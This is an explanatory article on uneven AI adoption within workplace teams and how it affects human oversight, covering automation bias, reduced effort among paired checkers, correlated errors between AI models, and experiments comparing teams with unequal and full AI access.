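# Uneven AI Adoption Within Teams and the Quality of Human Oversight

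## What is uneven AI adoption in a team, and what does human oversight consist of?

Uneven AI adoption means that members of a team use AI tools to clearly different degrees, either by choice or because some lack access. Human oversight is the work people do to check what AI helps produce and to take responsibility for it. Uneven adoption affects oversight because colleagues depend on one another's work. For example, a nurse acts on a doctor's note, and one programmer approves another's change. When only some colleagues use AI, both the work and the way it is checked change, often without anyone planning it.

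A hypothetical team of six clinicians shares patients and signs off one another's notes. Their hospital gives all six an ambient scribe, software that records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note. Two use it for nearly every visit. A third uses it for a sore throat but writes the note herself when a patient has five chronic conditions. The fourth tried it and went back to typing because correcting the drafts took longer than writing the notes. The fifth has an Android phone, which can't run the software, and the sixth does not want any AI in the medical record.

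The members of this invented team have reasons that real clinicians have given. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville switched on an AI scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. Eleven weeks later, about half of them had used it, and 20.1% of visit notes contained its text. Clinicians' reasons for limited use included not having an iPhone, reluctance to use AI for documentation, slow editing, and patients too complex for the software to capture.

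Heavy users use AI for most of the relevant work, light users for some of it, and non-users for none. Researchers define these categories differently, so a heavy user in one study may be a light user in another. The author of a piece of work is the person who produces it, with or without AI, and the reviewer is the colleague who checks it. A mixed pair is two people responsible for the same case, only one of whom uses AI.

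### Access, choice and the individual case

AI use can differ within such a team because of unequal access, personal choice, or choices that vary from case to case. Distinguishing these causes helps because buying the fifth clinician an iPhone would not address the sixth clinician's objection.

Access can depend on equipment as well as licences. Vanderbilt bought a licence for everybody, partly because its staff split their time between so many roles that a selective list would have left out people who also wrote notes. Clinicians without an Apple device still could not start using the tool.

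Some employees choose not to use AI even when their employer makes it available. *AI in the Workplace*, by Kemp, reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. Among non-users with access to AI through their employer, 46% prefer to keep working the way they do now, 43% are ethically opposed to using AI, 43% worry about privacy, security or compliance, and 39% do not believe AI can help with their work. Infrequent users often prefer their current way of working too, but only 25% of them object on ethical grounds. Many non-users would therefore not start using AI just because they received training.

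In Stanford's emergency department, 100 senior physicians decided patient by patient whether to use an AI scribe. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, analysed 10,344 encounters and found that the physicians used the scribe in 18.2% of them. Based on the study's counts, they used it in roughly 40% of telemedicine visits but 10% of visits in the main emergency rooms, and for about 11% of patients in the second most urgent category but 19% of less urgent patients. Counting users would not show this variation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that half the clinicians in a multisite emergency network (166 of 329) used a scribe, but only 8.6% of all notes were AI-drafted.

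Case-by-case use is the hardest kind for a reviewer to see. Knowing that a colleague uses AI gives the reviewer little indication of whether they used it for a particular note, unless the note is labeled. Stanford's system included such a label, a section recording that the physician had notified the patient and reviewed the draft.

### How uneven use is

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use varied widely by industry. It was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in seven others.

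The gap between colleagues may also be widening. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 members of Gallup's panel from 2023 to early 2026. After 2024, frequent use grew mainly because occasional users began using AI more often, and much less because new people started. If the same is true within teams, existing users are using AI more while some of their colleagues have still not started.

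None of these percentages measures the spread within a team, though. Suppose that half of all employees use AI and that everyone works in a team of six. The users could all sit together, in teams where everybody uses AI, with teams of pure non-users next door. Or every team could have three users and three non-users. A pollster would report 50% in both worlds. In the first world no two teammates differ, while in the second 9 of the 15 possible pairs in every team are mixed. For a team of $n$ people with $k$ users, the share of mixed pairs is

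$$\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)},$$

which is zero when everyone or no one uses AI and highest when the team splits down the middle. Even a single user among six makes a third of the pairs mixed.

For *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) collected 98 interviews in one software company and asked people to rate how often they used AI, from 0 ("rarely") to 5 ("most working days"). In the ten teams that answered the same questionnaire, the share scoring 4 or 5 ranged from one person in five to five in seven, so each of those teams had both frequent and less frequent users. In an eleventh team, whose form used slightly different labels, 31 of 33 people scored 4 or 5. The groups are very small, only people willing to talk were interviewed, and a low score does not mean that someone never used AI. Still, this is the most direct evidence here on how AI use varies within teams, and it suggests that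 a mix of frequent and less frequent users was normal in that company.

Other studies compare larger groups. Moe, Berntzen and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation*, found that daily use at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 was 55.6% in one editorial unit and 17.6% in another, a difference attributed to the type of content and to work culture. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which covers 35 European countries, reports that younger, more educated and male workers are more likely to use generative AI than others in the same occupation.

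Seniors often review juniors' work, and two sources seem to conflict on which group uses AI more. Kemp reports that in organisations where AI is available, 67% of leaders use it at least a few times a week, against 46% of employees without management duties. But *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which examined workplace ChatGPT accounts at 1,764 organisations, found that early-career workers send eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in their own firm, while managers and executives send fewer. These findings can both be true, because Gallup asks all employees, whereas the account records cover only active users and so leave out a junior who never opens ChatGPT. Junior staff may well divide into very heavy users and people who hardly use it, which would give a senior reviewer two different kinds of work to check.

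This evidence describes who uses AI but does not compare how well mixed and uniform teams catch errors. Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Joins the Team!* that research on software development has mostly studied adoption by individuals and has largely not explored the social consequences for teams.

### Why colleagues diverge

People given the same tool for the same job can differ in how well they use it and how much they trust it. A Portuguese programme that reimburses citizens for energy-efficient home improvements received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven supporting documents each. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes software built to read the documents, compare them with the application form and fill in a checklist of more than 80 items for the human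 reviewer. Reviewers who had helped develop it were enthusiastic. Among those who joined later, experienced evaluators often reported large time savings, up to 40%, while others struggled to use the tool or lost confidence after running into errors, most of which were minor mistakes or false alarms.

The result was a split between willing users and people who became very cautious or critical whenever the system made a mistake. Marques and colleagues do not report how many people were in each group. As the system's developers, they treat the critics mainly as people who need clearer explanations, which may be right when the errors are harmless. For oversight, however, a colleague who becomes suspicious after seeing a mistake may be reacting reasonably, depending on how often the tool is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

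Colleagues can also influence whether someone uses an AI tool. For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at one public clinic in Singapore, where software sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal before a radiologist had reported on them. One doctor described a "herd effect" and said she might not use the tool if many colleagues didn't. Another said that a team's good opinion of it would make him want to use it more. A third resisted being swayed by colleagues, because wide use does not make a tool correct and she would be the one calling the patient back.

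Doctors who trusted their own reading of X-rays also found the software more valuable, because they were ready to act on its result at once. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist. All 20 doctors interviewed had used the software at least once, so the sample excludes anyone who had refused it from the start.

Imitation and bad experiences probably have opposite effects on how evenly a team adopts AI. Imitation should make teammates more alike and teams more different from each other, while an error will divide teammates if one dismisses it and another cannot forget it. Neither study measured this, so it remains a guess.

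### The three jobs of oversight

"Human oversight" covers three jobs that are easily confused: catching errors, reviewing a colleague's work and answering for the result. People at the Singapore clinic did all three. If the software marked an X-ray normal, a doctor could act on it before the radiologist's report arrived. Radiologists still reported on every X-ray, and the clinic could call the patient back if a report showed a problem.

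Catching errors means finding mistakes, whoever or whatever made them. The doctor who spots a shadow on a "normal" image is doing this. Part of the job is verification, which means checking AI output against the source, the patient, the code's behaviour or one's own judgement before relying on it. Researchers can measure performance by the miss rate, the share of real errors that a checker fails to catch. They sometimes plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, so that they know what there was to find.

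Reviewing a colleague's work is broader. The radiologist judges the whole image and can discuss it with the doctor who ordered it. A reviewer needs enough time, some understanding of how the author worked, and the willingness to object. A reviewer may also send back an error-free note if the next clinician could not use it.

Answering for the result means being the person who must explain it, put it right and bear the consequences. One of the Singapore doctors said that without the radiologists, all the responsibility would fall on the family doctor, which she called "quite unfair". A person can hold this job without doing either of the others. For example, a clinician who signs a note without reading it still answers for it.

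Automation bias threatens the first job most directly. It is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of searching and judging for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses something because the tool missed it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion.

In the Portuguese checklist, the software marked an item "No Verification Needed" when the form and the document matched and "Manual Check" when they did not. A reviewer who passes a false invoice amount because it was marked "No Verification Needed" commits an omission error. Rejecting a valid claim because the software misread a blurry scan, without looking at the scan, is a commission error. In a test on 200 applications, the software's output was accurate for 88% of the fields, and it rarely missed a real discrepancy.

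Not all reliance is bias, however. The designers of the checklist wanted reviewers to skip the reassuring items, and much of the time saved comes from doing so. The Singapore figures show the risk of this approach. An earlier validation found that about 9 in 100 X-rays marked normal were abnormal, even though the clinic had set the software to miss as few abnormalities as reasonably possible. Doctors who stop examining the X-rays marked normal, rather than using the software as a first sort, depend on the radiologist to find the abnormalities it missed.

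A Romanian hospital survey has some bearing on whether heavy AI users are the most prone to automation bias. Non-users are also at risk, because they can sign off on a colleague's omission in an AI-drafted note without ever having seen the tool.

### Four pairings of author and reviewer

AI may be used by the author, the reviewer, both, or neither, and each of these four combinations can succeed or fail in its own way. Light users use AI in some cases and not others, so a combination describes a piece of work more than it describes two people. One person also doesn't always have to check the other. For example, two radiologists may read the same mammogram as equals, each choosing whether to use AI.

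When one user checks another's work, the reviewer knows the tool's usual faults. Clinicians at Vanderbilt complained of scribe drafts that were repetitive or contained irrelevant or inaccurate statements, and someone who has corrected dozens of these drafts knows where to look. But both people may rely on the software and miss the same errors it does. Their misses therefore tend to be correlated, so the second check adds less than the reviewer's own accuracy would suggest. One of Verì's interviewees mentions using one AI model to check another's output, which might reduce this correlation, but there is no evidence that it made the work more correct.

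A non-user can review a user's work without being influenced by the tool. But this reviewer may not know what the tool typically gets wrong, and a fluent draft looks much like a careful one. If AI lets the author produce more, the review load (the amount of work waiting relative to the time available to check it) also rises. Review also depends on goodwill. Moe and colleagues describe a software team at TV 2 in which one developer used AI throughout the work and another distrusted it. After a fault in the live product was linked to AI-generated code, the sceptic began to scrutinise the enthusiast's code more closely, while other developers grew reluctant to review anything they suspected an AI had written. This example comes from an interviewee's account of a single team.

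In the reverse case, an AI user reviews work that a non-user produced by hand. The tool may catch mistakes that both people would have missed, such as a missing dose or an untested branch of code. It may also raise a false alarm that leads the reviewer to change something that was right, or flag nothing, which may lead the reviewer to read less closely. An author who cannot see the tool will find its objections hard to contest. The reviewer may also put confidentiality at risk by entering a colleague's work into an outside system. In Verì's company, 59 of 65 respondents either knew of no policy on AI and data handling or were unclear about its details.

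When neither the author nor the reviewer uses the AI tool, they work as everyone did before it arrived. Neither can be misled by its suggestions, and the author can usually explain every line. But they also don't have the tool to catch errors they miss. They may both miss the same errors, because people with the same training, working late on the same shift, tend to overlook the same things.

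## When does a second checker help, and when does a shared AI tool cancel the benefit?

A second checker is useful only for the errors that the first one missed. How many of those the second checker catches depends on how often each of them misses errors and on whether they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that the first checker misses a share $m_1$ of the errors in a piece of work and the second misses a share $m_2$. The share that gets past both of them is

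$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

The symbol $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is zero when the misses are independent, so that an error the first checker overlooked is no harder for the second to catch than any other. It is positive when both tend to overlook the same errors, and negative when each tends to catch what the other overlooks. The product $m_1 m_2$ is the share of errors that two independent checkers would let through, and the rest of the formula adjusts for overlap. The square root scales this adjustment, because two checkers who rarely miss an error can have few misses in common. The formula follows directly from the definition of a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to pairs of language models.

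For example, if two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they use the same AI tool and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the overlap adds 8 percentage points (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), so 12% get past both, three times as many, even though each checker is just as accurate.

If a non-user replaces one of the two and misses errors independently of the remaining user, the non-user could miss 60% of all errors and the pair would still let through only 12% (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). The table gives the same illustrative calculation for other correlations, again with users who each miss 20%.

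| Correlation between two users' misses | Errors that get past both users | Miss rate at which an independent non-user does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The comparison assumes that the non-user is independent, checks everything and has enough time. Modest departures from these assumptions make a large difference. If the non-user's misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the user's, the advantage disappears once the non-user misses about 40% of errors, rather than 60%. Suppose instead that the non-user is as accurate as anyone else, missing 20% of the errors in what they read, but has time to read only half of the work. They then miss 60% of the errors overall, which eliminates the advantage.

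The formula also gives only the share of errors that get through, not how many. If AI prevents many errors from entering the work, two AI users can let a larger share through and still leave fewer errors. For example, two users who start with 30 errors and let through 12% leave 3.6, while two independent non-users who start with 100 and let through 4% leave 4.

### Where users and non-users fail

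An automated aid can help people catch most problems but make them more likely to miss the ones it overlooks. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick, reported their position as they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

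The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. But on the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, students with it responded correctly to an average of 83.0, and students without it to 71.9.

Skitka tested individuals, but the averages allow a rough estimate of how pairs would do. If both members work as hard as they would alone, and their failures are independent within each kind of event, two people without the aid would both fail on about 3.0 of these 94 events. In a mixed pair, both would fail on about 1.0, because the person with the aid covers most of the ordinary events and the person without it covers nearly all of the silent ones.

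Two people with the aid would both fail on about 1.3 events, almost as few as the mixed pair. This assumes that they overlook the silent events independently. If they overlook exactly the same ones, the figure rises to about 2.7. Much of the case for including a non-user therefore depends on how often two users overlook the same events when the tool fails, which this experiment did not measure.

### Less effort when someone else is also checking

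The estimate above also assumes that people try as hard with a partner as they would alone. Psychologists call the drop in effort on shared tasks social loafing, and it can occur without AI. Skitka's report cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Teams were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. The NASA report appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, using the simulator and aid described above. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot"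 helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems.

The aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and having a second person had no detectable effect on either. Requiring people to verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside them. Explaining the two types of error beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but didn't change omission errors.

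The co-pilots may have made no difference because they loafed, because they trusted the same faulty aid, or because they were busy with their multiplication. We can't tell which, because the experiment did not record what each person looked at. The students were also novices. Automation bias persisted among crews of professional pilots in a companion study, apparently the one that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 2001. But that study had no pilots working alone, so we can't tell from it how much the second pilot contributed.

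Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin recorded each person's checks in a simulated chemical plant, where an automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could open the raw data to verify the diagnosis. In a 2007 study, Domeinski and colleagues found that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often and were more likely to miss its failures. However, people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair had little room to do better.

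In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared the combined checks of a pair with those of one person. They told some of the 36 participants that they were solely responsible for the monitoring. They told the others that they shared it with the person at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85 each. The two partners together covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

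These figures can be used to distinguish loafing from overlap. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. At their actual, lower rate of checking, independent choices would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the 125 they did cover. On this rough calculation, the pairs lost coverage because each person checked less, not because both checked the same diagnoses.

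Loafing may depend on whether anyone can tell who did the work. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had 46 participants work alone, with a partner, or with a partner while expecting feedback on their own performance. Those who had a partner but expected no feedback checked less than both other groups. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that people sharing the task caught 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that a pair did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, pairs again did better than one person.

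If sharing a task makes each checker 25% less likely to catch an error, most of the benefit of a second checker is lost even when their misses are independent. For example, a checker who catches 80% of errors alone would catch only 60% when sharing the task. Two such checkers would together miss 16% of errors, compared with 20% for one person working alone. If their misses have a correlation of about 0.17, the pair does no better than one person. Cymek and colleagues cite a theoretical calculation by Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews can do worse.

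A reviewer usually sees what the author has already done. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received the pictures after a robot had apparently inspected the boards and marked their defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but left out five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

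Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same amount of each picture. The students who followed the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. An employer who tracked only the time spent on each review would have missed the difference. Because measured effort was similar, it is unclear whether this was social loafing or misplaced trust in the robot.

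The robot probably still improved the overall result. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five would finish with about 98% of the defects marked, compared with roughly 80% for students working alone. A tool can therefore make reviewers less attentive and still reduce the number of missed errors, as long as the tool itself rarely misses any.

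People can also work harder because they expect a partner to do badly, which psychologists call social compensation. The developer at TV 2 who began to scrutinise a colleague's AI-assisted code after a fault may be an example. People can also put in less effort when their partner seems dependable. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. A reviewer's opinion of a colleague's AI use, accurate or not, could therefore raise or lower the effort they put into the review.

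### When author and reviewer use different AI models

Two AI users may be less likely to miss the same errors if they use different models. The available studies test models without people checking the output, so they show how much independence different models could bring to a review but don't measure how much two colleagues would get.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests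 that better models may not make more independent reviewers.

Agreement on wrong answers matters for review. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The 60% figure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not the $\rho$ in the formula above.

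*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured $\rho$ for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing another company's model helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies.

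People were more independent in the same study. Kohli estimated that ten human judges provide as much information as four to six fully independent ones, which implies a correlation between people of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This estimate probably overstates their independence, because a mistake shared by most of the 100 people would count as the correct answer.

Reducing the correlation also helps little if the replacement model makes more errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose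 from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some models that appeared only in mixed-family pairs were less accurate than average, which offset part of the gain.

The illustrative checkers show the same trade-off. With miss rates of 20% each, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of errors that escape both checkers from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering one checker's miss rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 has almost the same effect. A team choosing a second model should therefore consider how well it finds errors at least as much as who made it.

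*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary review, using 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from a different company, together found 56.7%. Claude missed 94 errors in its single review, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

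This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. In a comparison on 29 of the 30 items, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that could be due to chance. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than same-model review. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because it relied partly on matching keywords with error descriptions in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that comparison were in English.

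For a whole team, knowing the correlation between every pair would not be enough to tell how often everyone fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows this for groups of three or more models. In one mathematics test, 17 models were all wrong on 5.2% of problems. In a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions they had all answered. Adding more models could help a great deal in the science test, but it could not fix the mathematics problems that every model got wrong.

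### What this means for each pairing

No experiment described here compares mixed pairs with uniform ones. In the flight and chemical-plant studies, both partners monitored the same automation. The conclusions about the four pairings are therefore inferences from the arithmetic and from studies of its separate steps.

When an AI user reviews another user's work, both may catch more errors than they would unaided, but the second check is weakest where the tool fails. In the closest evidence, Skitka's study of crews, the second member added no measurable benefit. None of these studies measured the correlation between the errors of two people who share an AI tool. It could be lower than the correlation between two models if both people verify the output, or close to 1 on the tool's errors if neither does. Using a different model is likely to help somewhat if it is about as good. Checking the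 source is probably a better safeguard, because it can reveal an error that both models share.

A non-user reviewing a user's work has the advantage in the table only if they are independent of the tool's output as well as the tool itself. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot did not operate it, but they still missed more of the defects that it had missed. A doctor reviewing a colleague's scribe-drafted note could make the second check much more independent by comparing the note with the recording or asking the patient. The non-user must also keep up the effort, which may be hard after months of mostly correct drafts.

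The reverse pairing, in which a user reviews a non-user's work, may benefit most. The tool played no part in the non-user's mistakes, so it has a good chance of catching some of them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. This suggests that they notice different problems, although some of what each flagged may not have been an error. But if the reviewer reads only what the tool flags, the tool replaces the second person's check instead of adding to it. Reading the work before looking at the tool's comments should reduce this risk.

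Two checkers who don't use the AI tool avoid its errors, but they can still miss the same errors as each other. If Kohli's estimated correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between people applied to their work, two checkers with 20% miss rates would let through between 5% and 7% of errors, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Two users of the tool with the same miss rates and a correlation of 0.39 would let through about 10%. But good AI assistance may lower the users' miss rates. If it brought both down to 10%, they would let through only about 4.5% at the same correlation. Two non-users are therefore the safer pair only when the tool adds little accuracy, or when its failures are serious enough to outweigh the benefit of catching more ordinary errors.

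## Do teams in which only some members have AI do better work in experiments?

One experiment has directly compared mixed pairs with pairs in which both people had AI, and the mixed pairs did better work in less time. For *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University put 120 students into 60 pairs. Each pair sat together and wrote two 700-character press releases in Chinese, with up to 45 minutes for each. Nobody could use AI for the first, which was about an electric bicycle. For the second, about augmented-reality glasses, either one randomly chosen member or both members could use Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot.

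Marketing professionals, who did not know which teams had AI, graded the releases from 1 to 7 on writing, content and originality. The average grade was 5.65 with unequal access, 5.25 with full access and 4.98 with no AI. Teams took about 10, 15 and 30 minutes respectively. (The article's discussion states at one point that unequal access did not seem to affect time, but its results show a clear difference.)

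The 0.4-point gap between unequal and full access is large compared with the usual variation between teams, at about 0.8 standard deviations. But the estimate is imprecise, and the published standard errors imply that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

### Where the no-AI figures come from

The experiment had two groups, 40 teams with unequal AI access and 20 with full access. The article's abstract also mentions teams with no access, but the no-AI figures come from the same 60 teams' first task. The averages confirm this, since the first-task grades of the 40 teams (4.96) and the 20 teams (5.03) combine to give the published no-AI grade of 4.98, and the times match in the same way.

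| | Unequal access (40 teams) | Full access (20 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade, first task (no AI) | 4.96 | 5.03 |
| Grade, second task (AI) | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes, first task | 30.6 | 30.4 |
| Minutes, second task | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference in speech, first task | 0.618 | 0.591 |
| Difference in speech, second task | 0.631 | 0.510 |

This does not invalidate the comparison between unequal and full access. Teams were randomly assigned to the two conditions, both groups wrote about the same product at the same point in the session, and they had performed about equally well on the first task.

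The comparison with no AI is much weaker, because the AI task always came second and concerned a different product. By then the partners had practised working together, and the second product, augmented-reality glasses, may be easier to write about in an original way. Experts had judged the two tasks similar in difficulty, but the researchers acknowledge that the products could still have affected the results. Practice alone is unlikely to cut the time from 30 minutes to 10, but it could easily explain the full-access teams' gain of about 0.2 points. The experiment therefore does not establish that giving both partners AI improved their work.

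### From disagreement to better work

The researchers attribute the mixed pairs' better grades to cognitive diversity, meaning differences in the information and perspectives that team members bring to a task. They measured it with a method from Gurkan and Yan, in *Chatbot Catalysts*, who define it more narrowly as diversity in the information that members share. The researchers transcribed each team's conversation, gathered everything each person had said into one block of text, and used software to turn each block into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are the two lists, scaled to length 1, the difference between the partners is

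$$d = 1 - \mathbf{v}_1 \cdot \mathbf{v}_2.$$

It is zero when the two blocks have the same meaning, as far as the software can tell, and grows as they diverge.

Pairs in which only one partner had AI averaged 0.631 on this measure, compared with 0.510 for pairs in which both did. But the mixed pairs had scored 0.618 before anyone had AI. Unequal access therefore barely changed how different the partners were, while giving both of them AI made them more alike.

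The proposed explanation is that unequal access provokes disagreement, which brings out more varied ideas and so improves the work. Two coders classified each sentence of the conversations, with one category for negative remarks, which included disagreement, tension and antagonism. Such remarks made up about 2.6% of what teams said during the first task. In the second task, the researchers estimated that the share was about 2.8 percentage points higher in mixed pairs than in pairs with full access. Pairs who made more of these remarks also differed more in their speech, and greater differences in speech went with better grades.

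Even if the model is right, the path through disagreement accounts for only 0.06 points of the 0.40-point gap in grades. A separate path, through differences in speech but not disagreement, accounts for another 0.28 points.

The model may also be wrong about cause and effect. AI access was assigned at random, but disagreement was not, and partners with more ideas may both argue more and write better. The speech measure is imperfect too, because partners who think alike will still use different words if one reads out the chatbot's suggestions while the other asks questions. Speech within the teams differed nearly as much during the first task, when their grades were lowest, so differences alone did not produce good work.

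An increase of 0.1 in the speech measure was associated with a grade about 0.27 points higher overall and about 0.46 points higher for originality alone. Originality is useful in a press release but less so in oversight work such as checking a medication list, which requires accuracy.

Mixed pairs may have worked faster because one partner asked most of the questions. In the first task, the partner who asked more questions asked about 1.3 times as many as the other. In mixed pairs with AI, the ratio rose to roughly three. The researchers infer that the non-user asked and the user answered, although the ratio does not show who asked. They suggest that such questions may show deference to the person with AI. If so, the pairs could have saved time by checking less. However, the ratio includes both questions that check the work, such as "Where did that figure come from?", and questions that leave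 the decision to the user, such as "What should we write next?"

### One shared AI or one each

Mixed pairs might have done better simply because they had suggestions from one chatbot instead of two. An earlier experiment in China makes this explanation less likely. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) randomly assigned 435 professionals and students to 122 teams of three to five people. 42 teams had no AI, 41 shared one ChatGPT connection, and 39 had one connection per member. Every team wrote a digital strategy for a retail chain and a series of articles about job hunting, and six raters scored each piece from 1 to 10.

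Average quality was 5.59 without AI, 5.99 when the team shared one AI and 5.97 when each member had one. Sharing one AI rather than having one each made no detectable difference to quality, though the tasks and team sizes differed from those in Shanghai. Teams with one AI each may have taken somewhat longer, but the evidence for that is weak.

These results do not show what happens when one member uses AI and the others don't, because everyone on a team that shares one AI can suggest prompts, read the answers and see which ones the team rejects. When only one member of a pair uses AI, the other depends on what the user passes on, but can also form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) distinguishes between a shared AI that joins two programmers' conversation and a personal AI for each of them. Both programmers have AI in either arrangement,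 so neither arrangement provides a reviewer who has not seen any AI output.

Teams whose members each had their own AI produced work of nearly the same average quality as teams that shared one, but they were more likely to do either very well or very badly. The standard deviation of quality was 0.91 with individual AIs and 0.78 with a shared AI, although it was highest, at 1.14, without AI. Sharing may therefore look better to an organisation that is worried about serious mistakes and cares more about its worst work than its average.

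### When people choose how much to use AI

The Shanghai experiment assigned AI access at random, whereas the Gallup surveys show that many people without AI at work have chosen not to use it. About 95% of the Shanghai participants had used generative AI before, so the typical non-user knew these tools but was barred from them for up to 45 minutes. A colleague who refuses AI on principle may know less about its usual faults but be quicker to object. We can't tell from the experiment which matters more, or whether unequal access causes resentment over months of working together. The researchers limit their advice to short projects.

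The Tsinghua teams with one AI each are closer to a workplace where everyone has access to AI but uses it to different degrees. Li and colleagues measured how unevenly members used the AI with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does nearly everything. Teams did better when a few members wrote most of the text sent to the AI. Teams in which a few members had most of the exchanges with the AI did not do detectably better or worse.

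Li and colleagues conclude that teams may benefit from having "AI specialists". But their evidence is a correlation across 74 pieces of work, and no one was assigned to be a specialist. A capable member who writes long, careful prompts would both concentrate the team's AI use and improve its work. The analysis does not adjust for the total amount of prompt text, which was also correlated with higher quality.

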